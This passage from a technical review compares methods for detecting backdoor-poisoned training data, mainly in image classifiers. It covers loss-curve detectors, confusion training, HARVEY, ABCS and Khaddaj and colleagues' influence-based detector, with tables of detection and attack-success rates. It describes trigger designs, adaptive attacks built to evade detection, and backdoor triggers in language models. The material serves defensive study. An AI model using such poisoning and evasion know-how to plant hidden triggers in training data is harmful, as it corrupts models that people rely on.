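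These results come with a very high false positive rate. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, BaDLoss discarded 95.1% of the poisoned images. About 10% of the dataset was poisoned, and BaDLoss discarded 40% of the dataset, so it also removed roughly 34% of the clean images. It discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes and 52.5% in the smallest tenth. Alex and colleagues had expected this difference, because a network trained on few examples of a class produces erratic loss curves for them.

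A smaller cut would save clean data but would not stop the attacks. In a separate set of runs on CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues varied the share they discarded:

| Share discarded | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.3% | 82.2% |
| 20% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| 30% | 89.9% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 88.4% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 85.8% | 6.4% |

Discarding the highest-scoring 10% of images did not help on average. Only 8% were poisoned, so this would have removed them all if the score had ranked them above the clean images. Many of the highest scores must therefore have belonged to clean images with unusual curves.

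One likely reason is that large margins all give losses close to zero, so an unusually large margin barely changes a loss curve. A hard clean image with a loss of 1 stands out far more among images with losses of 0.1. The results for individual attacks fit this explanation fairly well. Images with a single-pixel trigger had a higher loss than clean images throughout, and discarding 20% of the data reduced that attack's success rate to 2.6%. Patch images had losses close to those of clean images, and the patch attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time after 20% of the data was discarded. Curves of margins instead of losses would preserve the differences between large margins, but Alex and colleagues did not try them.

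*SCR* (November 2026) also relies on known clean examples but compares features instead of loss curves. For each inspected sample, it finds the mixture of clean samples from the same class that best reproduces the sample's features, then examines what the mixture cannot reproduce. This should help with unusual but clean images, as long as the reference set contains similar ones.

### Loss curves after convergence

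Gao and colleagues use loss curves in almost the opposite way. Their method, Telltale, needs no examples known to be clean. The defender trains until the validation loss levels off, then continues training and keeps only the losses from this last stage, which is about the last 30 epochs of a typical 120-epoch CIFAR-10 run.

A small neural network compresses each curve into a shorter series of numbers. A Fourier transform then expresses that series as a sum of waves, giving the amplitude and phase of each. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups samples that lie close together and separates the outliers, without requiring the number of groups to be set in advance.

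| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poisoning rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| WaNet warp | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| Attack designed to hide poisoned samples among clean ones | 0.3% | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| None (clean dataset) | 0 | – | 1.24% |

These error rates are much better than those of BaDLoss, though Gao and colleagues tested one attack at a time. Their abstract states that the false positive rate never exceeded 0.61%, but the last two rows contradict this. A defender also can't tell from the number of flags whether a dataset is poisoned. At the rates in the table, the method flagged about 620 images in the clean dataset and about 329 in the one poisoned with Narcissus, of which 24 were poisoned and about 305 were clean.

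Telltale uses loss, so it also works where there are no classes and therefore no margins. For a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, it flagged all the poisoned images and 0.04% of the clean ones.

The separation depends heavily on the processing. With the patch trigger, using the full curves instead of the last stage lowered the true positive rate from 99.90% to 90.21% and raised the false positive rate from 0.17% to 2.13%. In another comparison, when Gao and colleagues removed both the compression and the Fourier transform, the method flagged 68.5% of the poisoned images and 47.1% of the clean ones.

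The Fourier transform alone cannot make two groups easier to separate, because it multiplies all distances between series by the same constant. Its large benefit must come from the conversion to amplitudes and phases, or from the change of scale. Scale matters because DBSCAN counts samples as neighbours only within a radius that the defender sets (5 in these experiments). If Gao and colleagues kept the same radius when they removed the transform, part of the drop may just reflect a radius that no longer suited the data.

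Telltale missed 67 of the 2,500 warped images, 40 of which the backdoored model did not assign to the target class. It also flagged 104 clean images in the same dataset, 61 of which the model misclassified. Most of the errors in both directions were therefore images whose labels the model had failed to learn. These images would also fall at the low end of a simple margin test.

### What the errors cost

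Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and 500 of the 50,000 examples in the dataset are poisoned. The detector flags 450 poisoned examples and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones, so about 15% of the 2,925 flagged examples are poisoned. The other 50 poisoned examples stay in the dataset.

The table applies some of the measured rates to the same dataset. Those rates come from different data, mostly with a higher share of poisoned examples, so the table's numbers are only a rough guide to scale.

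| Rates taken from | Poisoned examples removed | Poisoned examples left | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 450 | 50 | 2,475 |
| Telltale, BadNets patch | about 500 | 0 or 1 | 84 |
| *SEEP*, AG News | 499 | 1 | 6,623 |
| BaDLoss, GTSRB | about 476 | about 24 | about 16,800 |

Losing clean examples is often tolerable. BaDLoss discarded 40% of the data on CIFAR-10 and accuracy fell by about three percentage points, so discarding 5% should usually reduce it much less. Removing the examples with the lowest margins can even help if some of them are mislabelled. Pleiss and colleagues reduced the test error on CIFAR-100 by 1.2 percentage points by removing 13% of the training images. The damage is greater when the discarded examples come mostly from small classes, or when a company uses the flags to decide which data supplier is malicious, since the same detector would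 flag 2,500 examples even in an entirely clean dataset.

The 50 remaining poisoned examples are a bigger worry. After cleaning, the dataset has 47,075 examples and a poisoning rate of about 0.1%, a tenth of what it was, but that may still be enough to implant a backdoor. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, Narcissus reached a 98% attack success rate with 25 images, and Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 samples in a much larger set of faces. But the examples that escape are not a random selection. If most of them resemble the warped images that Telltale missed, the model had not learned to link them with the target class, and they may contribute little to the backdoor.

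The defender cannot easily check which of these is true, because measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. They could retrain on the cleaned data and run the detector again. If the detector's rates stayed the same, a second round would remove another 45 poisoned examples and about 2,350 clean ones, leaving 5 poisoned. But the rates would probably get worse, since the second model would have far fewer poisoned examples to learn the trigger from.

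## Can training be altered so that poisoned examples stand out?

A defender who trains a model normally and then examines it can use only the differences that the attack leaves between poisoned and clean examples. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* calls this workflow passive and argues that it is fragile. The differences can be faint when few examples are poisoned, and they vary between datasets and network designs. An attacker can also shrink them on purpose. The adaptive blend attack, for example, adds cover images like those of a partial backdoor, so the model relies less on the blended trigger.

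A proactive defender alters training to create a difference between poisoned and clean examples. The attacker cannot influence what happens to the dataset after handing it over, while the defender can train any model on it in any way. A model used just for detection only needs to treat poisoned and clean examples differently, so it doesn't have to be accurate.

The paper states the two approaches as optimisation problems. A passive defender takes the normally trained model as given and looks for the decision rule with the highest true positive rate, subject to a limit on the false positive rate. A proactive defender chooses the rule and the training procedure together. The proactive defender's best achievable true positive rate is at least as high, because normal training is one of the available procedures. But finding the best choice requires already knowing which examples are poisoned,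 so only experiments can show whether a particular change to training helps.

### Confusion training

The paper's own proposal, confusion training, poisons the suspect dataset a second time to spoil the model's knowledge of clean images. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way, which implants any backdoor.
2. The defender collects 2,000 clean images from a trusted source. They need no labels, since the backdoored model classifies clean images well enough to supply them.
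3. Training continues for 6,000 steps. Each step uses one batch of suspect examples with their given labels and one batch of the trusted images with random wrong labels, drawn afresh every time.
4. The defender ranks the whole dataset by loss, keeps the half with the lowest loss, and repeats the procedure on that half. Later rounds keep 20%, 4%, 2% and finally 1% of the original dataset.
5. After six rounds, the defender flags every example whose given label matches the model's prediction. This applies only to classes whose internal features look like two groups instead of one.

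The loss in step 3 gives most of the weight to the wrong labels:

loss = (1/20) × loss on suspect batch + (19/20) × loss on mislabelled batch

Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the network cannot distinguish the cats in the suspect dataset from the trusted cats. It is then trained on cats labelled "cat" with a weight of 0.05 and cats with each of the nine other labels with a weight of 0.95 / 9, or about 0.106. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these weights, which makes the margin for the given label, "cat", log(0.05 / 0.106), or about −0.75.

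The random labels in the confusion batch have to exclude each image's correct label. If the defender drew them from all ten classes, "cat" would get a probability of 0.145 and each other class 0.095. The margin would be +0.42, so the rule in step 5 would flag clean images. The labels also have to change at every step, because the network would otherwise memorise them and fit every image.

The trusted images contain no trigger, so none of the wrong labels contradict the link between the trigger and the target label. The trigger appears only in suspect examples, mostly with the target label, so the network can keep lowering its loss by raising the target logit whenever the trigger is present. Poisoned examples can therefore keep a positive margin while training pushes the margins of clean ones below zero. The repeated rounds widen the gap. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned and the rankings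 keep all of them, they make up 0.3% of the first round's data and 30% of the last round's.

An appendix supports this with a proof sketch for a two-class linear model. The model's weights are a sum of training samples, each multiplied by its label, so the mislabelled clean samples cancel the contribution of the correctly labelled ones, but nothing cancels the trigger's. However, the sketch covers only clean samples from the source class. Clean samples from the target class have the same label as the poisoned ones and would be harder to separate from them.

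### How well confusion training detects

The tests covered 14 types of attack and four datasets. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the researchers chose the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked well, often 0.3%. The table compares confusion training with activation clustering and SPECTRE, two passive detectors that look for separate groups in the network's features. SPECTRE uses robust statistics to do this. Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate.

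| Attack and dataset | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 2.5% | 100% / 2.0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| Warp, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% / 3.8% | 88.7% / 22.7% | 96.5% / 0.3% |
| Adaptive blend, CIFAR-10 | 0% / 3.6% | 90.2% / 2.0% | 96.2% / 3.5% |
| Warp, GTSRB | 0% / 3.3% | 0% / 10.2% | 99.6% / 0.6% |
| Adaptive blend, GTSRB | 0% / 6.9% | 0% / 3.5% | 98.3% / 1.6% |

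Both passive detectors perform much worse when the dataset changes, which fits the argument well. The setup matters too, since activation clustering did far worse against warps in *RPP*. Across all the attacks on these two datasets, confusion training caught at least 94.2% of the poisoned samples, and no retrained model had an attack success rate above 3.7%. On clean versions of the datasets, it flagged 2.2% and 3.3% of the examples.

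On ImageNet, with 1% of the images poisoned, confusion training caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that a harder classification task makes clean images harder to memorise during confusion training. The fourth dataset, Ember, contains features of Windows programs instead of images. Confusion training caught at least 99.8% of its poisoned samples and flagged 3.0% of the clean ones.

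Two attacks were chosen to make the trigger harder to learn once the model can no longer use natural features reliably. In the first, the attacker's label depends on the true class, so triggered images of class 1 are labeled class 2, and so on. The second rotates the image as the trigger instead of adding a pattern. The true positive rates fell to 86.6% and 83.6%, but detection was still good enough for retraining to reduce attack success to 5.7% and 7.2%.

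The need for trusted data is a bigger practical limit. Cutting the number of clean images from 2,000 to 250 raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to between 2.0% and 21.4%, depending on the attack, because the smaller set represents the clean data poorly. It also lowered the true positive rate for an adaptive patch attack from 96.0% to 84.3%. Results also depended on the network design. They were stable with ResNet-18 and the small network MobileNetV2, but the method often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are harder to train.

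### Holding the loss at a floor

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, had already altered training without trusted data. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned and found that the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks they plotted. For six of the nine, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

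Simply discarding the examples with the lowest loss did not work, because some poisoned examples still had a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples had a low loss as well. Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss for the early part of training. If ℓ is an example's ordinary loss, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

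Training minimizes an example's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but flips the sign of the loss below 0.5, which pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near 0.5, while poisoned examples, whose loss drops much faster, tend to fall below it.

At the end of this stage, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The rest of training minimises the loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the isolated 1%. In a CIFAR-10 dataset with 5,000 poisoned images, the isolated 1% is 500 images, so at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the other 99%. The method relies on the trigger being tied to a single class, so that unlearning the link on a few hundred images also removes it for the other poisoned images.

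Li and colleagues report that Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced attack success rates to near random guessing against ten attacks. The method did much worse in later tests with fewer poisoned examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, it left attack success above 95% for five of eleven attacks, even though the researchers had reduced the isolated share to 0.1%. For the adaptive blend attack, the success rate was 95.1%, compared with 84.8% without a defence. This agrees with Li and colleagues' own observation that the loss on poisoned examples falls more slowly when there are fewer of them.

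The method also has no way to detect that a dataset is clean, so it always isolates and unlearns 1% of the training examples.

### Strengthening a weak trigger

If detection fails because the backdoor is weak, a defender can try to strengthen the backdoor. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured a backdoor's strength by how much the trigger changes the activity of the neurons most sensitive to it. Across several attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, this strength correlated with detection performance (0.71).

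A defender cannot raise the poisoning rate or strengthen the trigger without knowing what it is, but can change how the network learns. Sharpness-aware minimisation is an existing training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even when the weights change slightly:

minimise over θ: the largest loss at θ + ε, for any ε of length at most ρ

Here θ is the vector of weights, and ρ is 0.1 in the experiments. In networks trained this way, the neurons already sensitive to the trigger responded to it more strongly. The method is normally used to improve accuracy on new data, and its benefit to detection is a side effect. Zhang and colleagues also prove, for a small two-layer network, that a sharpness-aware step raises a neuron's response to a poisoned sample more than an ordinary step does if the neuron is already closely tied to the target class.

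The method has no score of its own. The defender extracts features from the altered network, rescales them to reduce the spread among clean examples, and passes them to an existing detector. The rescaling uses clean examples, 250 per class in the tests. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the average true positive rate over ten attacks changed as follows:

| Detector | Change in true positive rate | Change in false positive rate |
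|---|---|---|
| Spectre | +29.8 points | −1.8 points |
| SCAn | +3.2 points | 0 |
| Spectral signatures | +24.2 points | −1.3 points |
| Activation clustering | +29.2 points | +4.0 points |
| Beatrix | +85.5 points | −2.3 points |

Only part of the improvement comes from the altered training, because rescaling also contributes. When spectral signatures were used to detect a blended trigger, the true positive rate was 32.9% with neither change, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with sharpness-aware training alone and 94.6% with both. The gains also depend on how poor the original detector was. Beatrix started with true positive rates below 7% for six of the ten attacks, while SCAn was already good and gained little.

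At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the average true positive rate stayed below 60%. But the attacks succeeded only 31.8% of the time on average, so there was only a weak backdoor to strengthen.

### Training a model to specialise in the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger's 2025 method, HARVEY, goes further. It starts by ranking the training examples by loss, then trains a reference model to learn the backdoor well and almost nothing else.

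A model first trains normally on all the data for 20 epochs. A new model then trains for 10 epochs on the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, and spends one epoch unlearning the other half by maximising the loss on it. This second model is used to split the whole dataset into suspected poisoned and clean examples. The half of the suspected poisoned examples with the lowest loss becomes the training data for the next round, and the results settle after about ten rounds.

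The final reference model is so specialised that it also flags most of the clean images in the target class. HARVEY recovers many of them with the reference model from the first round, which can still recognise some natural features. It then trains an ordinary model on all the images judged clean.

The ranking uses the reverse cross-entropy loss, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction in the usual formula. For an example whose given label has probability p, it simplifies to

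C × (1 − p)

where C is a constant. This runs from 0 to C, and HARVEY splits the data at C / 2, which is the same as p = 0.5.

Zhao and Wressnegger credit this loss with much of the method's success. When they replaced it with ordinary cross-entropy, clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.9% under the patch attack and from 93.6% to 84.1% under the warp attack. But both losses depend only on p and fall as p rises, so they rank the examples in the same order, and only the threshold differed. They set the cross-entropy threshold at 5.0, which corresponds to p = 0.007, and so treated any example with a higher p as poisoned. A cross-entropy threshold of log 2 would have given the same split as HARVEY's. The practical advantage of reverse cross-entropy is that its fixed range suggests a sensible cutoff.

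On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY detected an average of 99.7% of the poisoned images across six attacks, most at a 10% poisoning rate. It reduced the average attack success rate to 0.85%, while accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.6%. With the blended trigger, it detected all 5,000 poisoned images but also flagged about 2,160 clean ones, a false positive rate of 4.8%.

Two related methods also weaken the model's knowledge of clean data. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on the finding that predictions for poisoned examples are more stable under small changes to the image. Pu, Chen and colleagues use this to pick out a few examples that are probably clean. They make a backdoored model unlearn those examples, retrain it on the rest, and then treat as clean every example the model misclassifies. They report an average attack success rate of almost zero against eight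 attacks. In *Backdoor Poisoned Sample Detection via Reverse Forgetting* (2026), Yan and You make the model forget the clean majority while it continues to learn the suspected examples. They report an average true positive rate of 99.28% and a false positive rate of 0.06% against four well-known attacks.

### Keeping the examples the model is unsure about

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) presents ABCS, a method that selects a coreset instead of finding all the poisoned examples. A coreset is a smaller set of examples that is enough to train a good model. A model's predictions on poisoned examples soon become confident, so selecting examples with uncertain predictions should leave out most of the poison.

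The defender measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c over classes c, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. After a warm-up of 10 epochs, the defender computes the entropy of each example in each of 40 epochs, rescales each epoch's values to run from 0 to 1, and averages each example's values across epochs. Averaging is important because, in tests with a blended trigger, selecting by the entropy of a single epoch often let in many poisoned examples, particularly late in training, when the model was certain about most clean images too.

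Entropy alone was not enough against subtler triggers such as warps. In each of the 40 epochs, ABCS therefore trains on all the data and then partly unlearns the examples with above-average entropy by softening their labels. With ten classes, the target probability is 0.19 for the given label and 0.09 for each of the others, which keeps the network uncertain about these examples without pushing it to extremes.

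The tests on CIFAR-10 used eight attacks, mostly at a 5% poisoning rate. The table includes HARVEY and Anti-Backdoor Learning from the same experiments.

| | Clean accuracy, average | Attack success, average | Attack success, worst case | Accuracy when trained on a clean dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.4% | 95% or more | up to 100% | 94.6% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 88.6% | 25.6% | 62.4% | 83.4% |
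| HARVEY | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% | 93.8% |
| ABCS | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 94.8% |

HARVEY performed worst against the adaptive blend attack and was also unreliable against a trigger hidden in the image's low frequencies. Its original tests had included neither attack. ABCS may also have weaknesses to attacks it has not been tested against.

ABCS would be a very poor detector of poisoned examples. Its coreset contains about 55% of the images, so it discards thousands of clean ones. Under the adaptive blend attack, it left about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images in the coreset and excluded more than 40% of the clean images. Losing those clean images did almost no harm to accuracy, unlike the similar cut by BaDLoss, probably because BaDLoss removes unusual images, while ABCS removes easy ones, from which the final model has less to learn.

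### Are these scores still margins?

Confusion training does make poisoned examples stand out. Its final test checks whether the model predicts an example's given label. This happens exactly when the margin for that label is positive, so the test is a margin test with a threshold of zero. Pu and colleagues use the same test, and HARVEY's cutoff of p = 0.5 is slightly stricter.

Anti-Backdoor Learning ranks examples by loss, which follows the margin closely. Its loss floor of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the given label. With ten classes, the margin is then between 0.43 and 2.63, depending on how the remaining probability is spread. The softened labels in ABCS correspond to a margin of log(0.19 / 0.09), or 0.75. These methods therefore make poisoned examples stand out mainly by holding clean margins down, so the trigger doesn't have to produce an exceptionally large margin.

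ABCS does not rank by margin, however. Entropy takes no account of the given label, so it is low for any confident prediction, including one that contradicts the label. It also depends on every class, as two predictions over ten classes show:

| Probabilities | Entropy | Margin of the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one class, 0.1 for a second | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 for one class, the rest spread evenly over nine | 0.54 | 4.4 |

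The second prediction has the larger margin but also the higher entropy, so ABCS would be more likely to keep that example. In practice, the choice between margin and entropy may make little difference. Zhao and Wressnegger tried a margin-based score, and its accumulated version also kept almost all poisoned examples out of the coreset, though entropy gave slightly cleaner coresets and more accurate models.

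Sharpness-aware detection is the least like a margin test, because the detectors it is paired with use internal features. But it is closely related to the overfitting explanation for large margins, since it amplifies the abnormal activations that Wang and colleagues describe.

### What the extra training costs

The compute figures below are for CIFAR-10, relative to one ordinary training run in the same study. The figure for sharpness-aware training is an estimate based on each step needing two gradient calculations instead of one.

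| Method | Clean examples needed | Relative cost | Includes the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 2,000, unlabelled | about 1.9 | No |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | None | 1.1 | Yes |
| Sharpness-aware detection | 250 per class | about 2 | No |
| HARVEY | None | 1.8 | Yes |
| ABCS | None | 0.97 | Yes |

ABCS saves time because its final model trains on only about half of the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, ABCS took 1.25 times as long as ordinary training. Confusion training took 150 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 77 minutes for a passive detector. Both still require training the final model afterward.

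The extra computation matters less when the final model is large, because a small network can clean the data for it. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* used ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters, to clean ImageNet, and then trained a vision transformer with about 150 million parameters on what remained. The transformer was about 80.7% accurate, and none of the three attacks succeeded.

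## Can a poisoned example be told apart from a rare natural feature?

The detectors described so far rely on poisoned examples differing measurably from clean ones, for example in how quickly the model learns them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no such difference has to exist. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, an approach from robust statistics, where most of the data come from a known distribution and an attacker supplies the rest. Its guarantees require knowing something about the clean distribution, such as how rare extreme values are. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a defender has no general rule for which images don't belong.

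Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label images of other things "cat" if they contained a hat. The hat works as a backdoor trigger, but each poisoned image is a correctly labelled cat in a hat, which an unpoisoned dataset could also contain.

Their other example, which involves no attacker, is ImageNet's "tennis ball" class, which consists largely of photographs with a small yellow ball in them. Pasting such a ball onto an unrelated image often makes an ordinary model predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that a defender can single it out only by assuming something about the data or the attack.

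### Natural backdoors

Features like the tennis ball are natural backdoors, which Wang and colleagues call intrinsic, and they are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found 315 of them in 56 models downloaded from the internet. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the same wrong class. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the result for 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

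Attackers can also exploit objects that already appear in public datasets. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that ImageNet and Open Images contain many photographs in which one object appears next to another. An attacker can turn the second object into a physical trigger by relabelling some of these photographs, without editing the images themselves.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that for any detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that there are infinitely many possible samples and that the attacker's samples may overlap slightly with clean ones. The result holds even if the detector sees the whole training set, knows the exact distribution of clean data, and only has to decide whether the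 set is poisoned.

If the number of possible samples is finite, the training set needed for detection grows roughly with the square root of that number. For colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, that square root has about 3,700 digits. This is a worst-case result, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work against particular attacks. The limit also disappears if poisoned samples could never occur in clean data, but some could, such as a picture of a cat in a hat.

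### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by their assumptions and give a way in which each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the network's internal features | Adaptive attacks make the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as being small | A hat is large but looks natural |
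| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Some clean-label attacks use images that do help |
| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

The third assumption comes from *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021), which defines two sets of examples as incompatible if training on one does not improve performance on the other. The algorithm repeatedly trains on a sample of the data and keeps the examples with the lowest loss, until it has a group where training on the group mainly improves performance on the group itself. After splitting the whole dataset this way, it trains a model on each group and uses the models' votes to decide which groups are clean. This reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 test scenarios.

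### Strength as the slope of the margin

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. They measure a feature's strength by how an example's margin changes as more of the other training examples carry that feature.

Let z be a training example with the feature. Consider all models trained on random subsets of the data that contain exactly k examples with the feature but do not contain z. The output function g(k) is the average margin of z over these models, averaged again over every z that has the feature. The strength at k is

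g(k + 1) − g(k)

For example, if g(100) is 2.00 and g(101) is 2.03, the strength at 100 is 0.03. For a poisoned image, this is the margin of the target class. Leaving z out of training matters because a network could otherwise memorise its label.

A typical cat image may have a large margin, but removing one other cat image from the training set would reduce that margin only slightly. Adding a photograph of a rare dog breed can noticeably help the model with other dogs of that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, unlike grass or sky.

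Suppose p examples are poisoned and each model trains on a fraction α of the data. The formal assumption is that the trigger's strength at k = αp exceeds, by at least some gap δ, the strength of every other feature carried by p examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by noting that the attack succeeds. The model rarely gives triggered images the target label when it is trained without poisoned examples, so g(0) is low, but it usually does when trained with all p of them, so g(p) is high. The curve must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and p. But it need not be steep at αp, and a natural feature's curve could be steeper.

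### The experiment with 100,000 models

To measure g(k), Khaddaj and colleagues put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to class 0. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. For each image they examined, they took the models that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many poisoned images each had trained on, and averaged the image's margin within each group.

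The margins of poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images, while those of clean images stayed flat. This fits the overfitting explanation, since the poisoned images depend on one another through the shared trigger.

However, random halves of the dataset show only a short piece of the curve. If 500 images are poisoned, nearly all halves contain between 205 and 295 of them, so the experiment doesn't directly measure what happens near 0 or 500. The published numbers are also inconsistent. The plot in the conference version of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* runs from 24 to 52 poisoned images, which would fit a dataset with about 75 poisoned images rather than 500.

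### From influence to a detector

A defender doesn't know which images carry the trigger, so they cannot group the models by k. Khaddaj and colleagues instead estimate how much every training example influences the margin of every other. They use datamodels, an existing technique that approximates the result of training by a sum:

expected margin of z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all examples i in the training subset

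The weight w(z, i) is the influence of example i on z. For CIFAR-10, the 2.5 billion weights (50,000 × 50,000) are estimated from the margins of the 100,000 models.

The strength of any feature follows from these weights. All the subsets have the same size, so including one more example with the feature means leaving out one without it. The strength is therefore approximately

mean weight of examples with the feature − mean weight of examples without it

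averaged over all z that have the feature. Suppose the average weight on a poisoned image's margin is 0.020 for other poisoned images and 0.001 for clean ones. Swapping one clean image for a poisoned one then raises the margin by 0.019.

If the trigger is the strongest feature, the poisoned examples are the group of p examples that most increase one another's margins. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that maximising this total finds exactly the poisoned set if

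δ > 2pC √ε n^(1/4)

Here n is the number of training examples, ε bounds the mean squared error of the datamodels, and C is a constant. So the trigger has to be the strongest feature by a clear gap, and the influence estimates have to be accurate enough to detect that gap.

The gap is necessarily small because the maximisation covers every set of p images, including the poisoned set with one image swapped for a clean one. In the simplest case, where only poisoned images influence one another, that swap weakens the set by a fraction of only about 2/p, or 0.3% for 750 poisoned images. Recovering the poisoned set exactly is therefore hard, though a defender can manage with less than exact recovery.

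The theorem also assumes that the defender knows p and can solve the maximisation exactly. In practice p is unknown, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate search to which the theorem does not apply:

1. Pick a group size from a list of ten, running from 10 to 5,120.
2. Start with a random group of that size and keep making the swap that most increases the total, until no swap helps.
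3. Repeat this from 1,000 random starting groups for each size.
4. Score each example by how many of the final groups contain it, giving more weight to small groups.
5. Remove the 10% of examples with the highest scores and retrain.

### Detection results and cost

The tests covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, a small image classifier. The table gives the AUROC of the scores, which is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. The last column gives the results Khaddaj and colleagues got when they tested the algorithm of Jin and colleagues.

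| Attack | Poisoning rate | AUROC | Attack success, no defence | After removal | With Jin and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| False labels | 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| False labels | 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| False labels | 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, perturbed images | 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
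| Clean-label, perturbed images | 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label, no perturbation | 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Clean-label, no perturbation | 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

The influence-based detector worked against all eight attacks, but it was clearly better than Jin and colleagues' defence only against the last two. The poisoned images in those two attacks keep their natural features, so they can help the model classify clean images, which violates the incompatibility assumption. Against the other six attacks, the older defence did slightly better. It also reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the influence-based detector.

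Part of that loss comes from discarding clean images. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned, removing 10% of the data discards at least 8.6% of the clean images, even with perfect scores. Khaddaj and colleagues removed 20% for the second attack in the table.

This method needed far more computation than those in the previous section, because each attack required 100,000 models. At about 40 seconds per model, this took 16 graphics cards roughly a day, which was feasible only because the images and the network are small.

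A blog post also titled *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* suggests replacing datamodels with a faster way to estimate influence, such as TRAK. But *Delta-Influence* (2024) warns that faster estimates based on gradients are often less reliable for complex models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested three such estimates on two language models, starting from an input known to contain a trigger. The example ranked most influential had the same trigger 72% to 82% of the time when the training data contained one trigger, and 16% to 43% of the time when it contained five. Comparing the models' internal representations instead found an example with the same trigger at least 96% of the time.

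### Is the trigger really the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues checked their assumption by computing, from the influence weights, how strongly each training image responded to the poisoned ones. In seven of the eight attacks, this response separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of at least 97%. But the check uses the true list of poisoned images, and it does not compare the trigger with any natural feature. The scores in the table are a better test, because the search has to find the poisoned group without that list. For the third attack, the AUROC was 98.0% with the list and 74.4% without it. Either the search often missed the best group, or other groups were about as strong.

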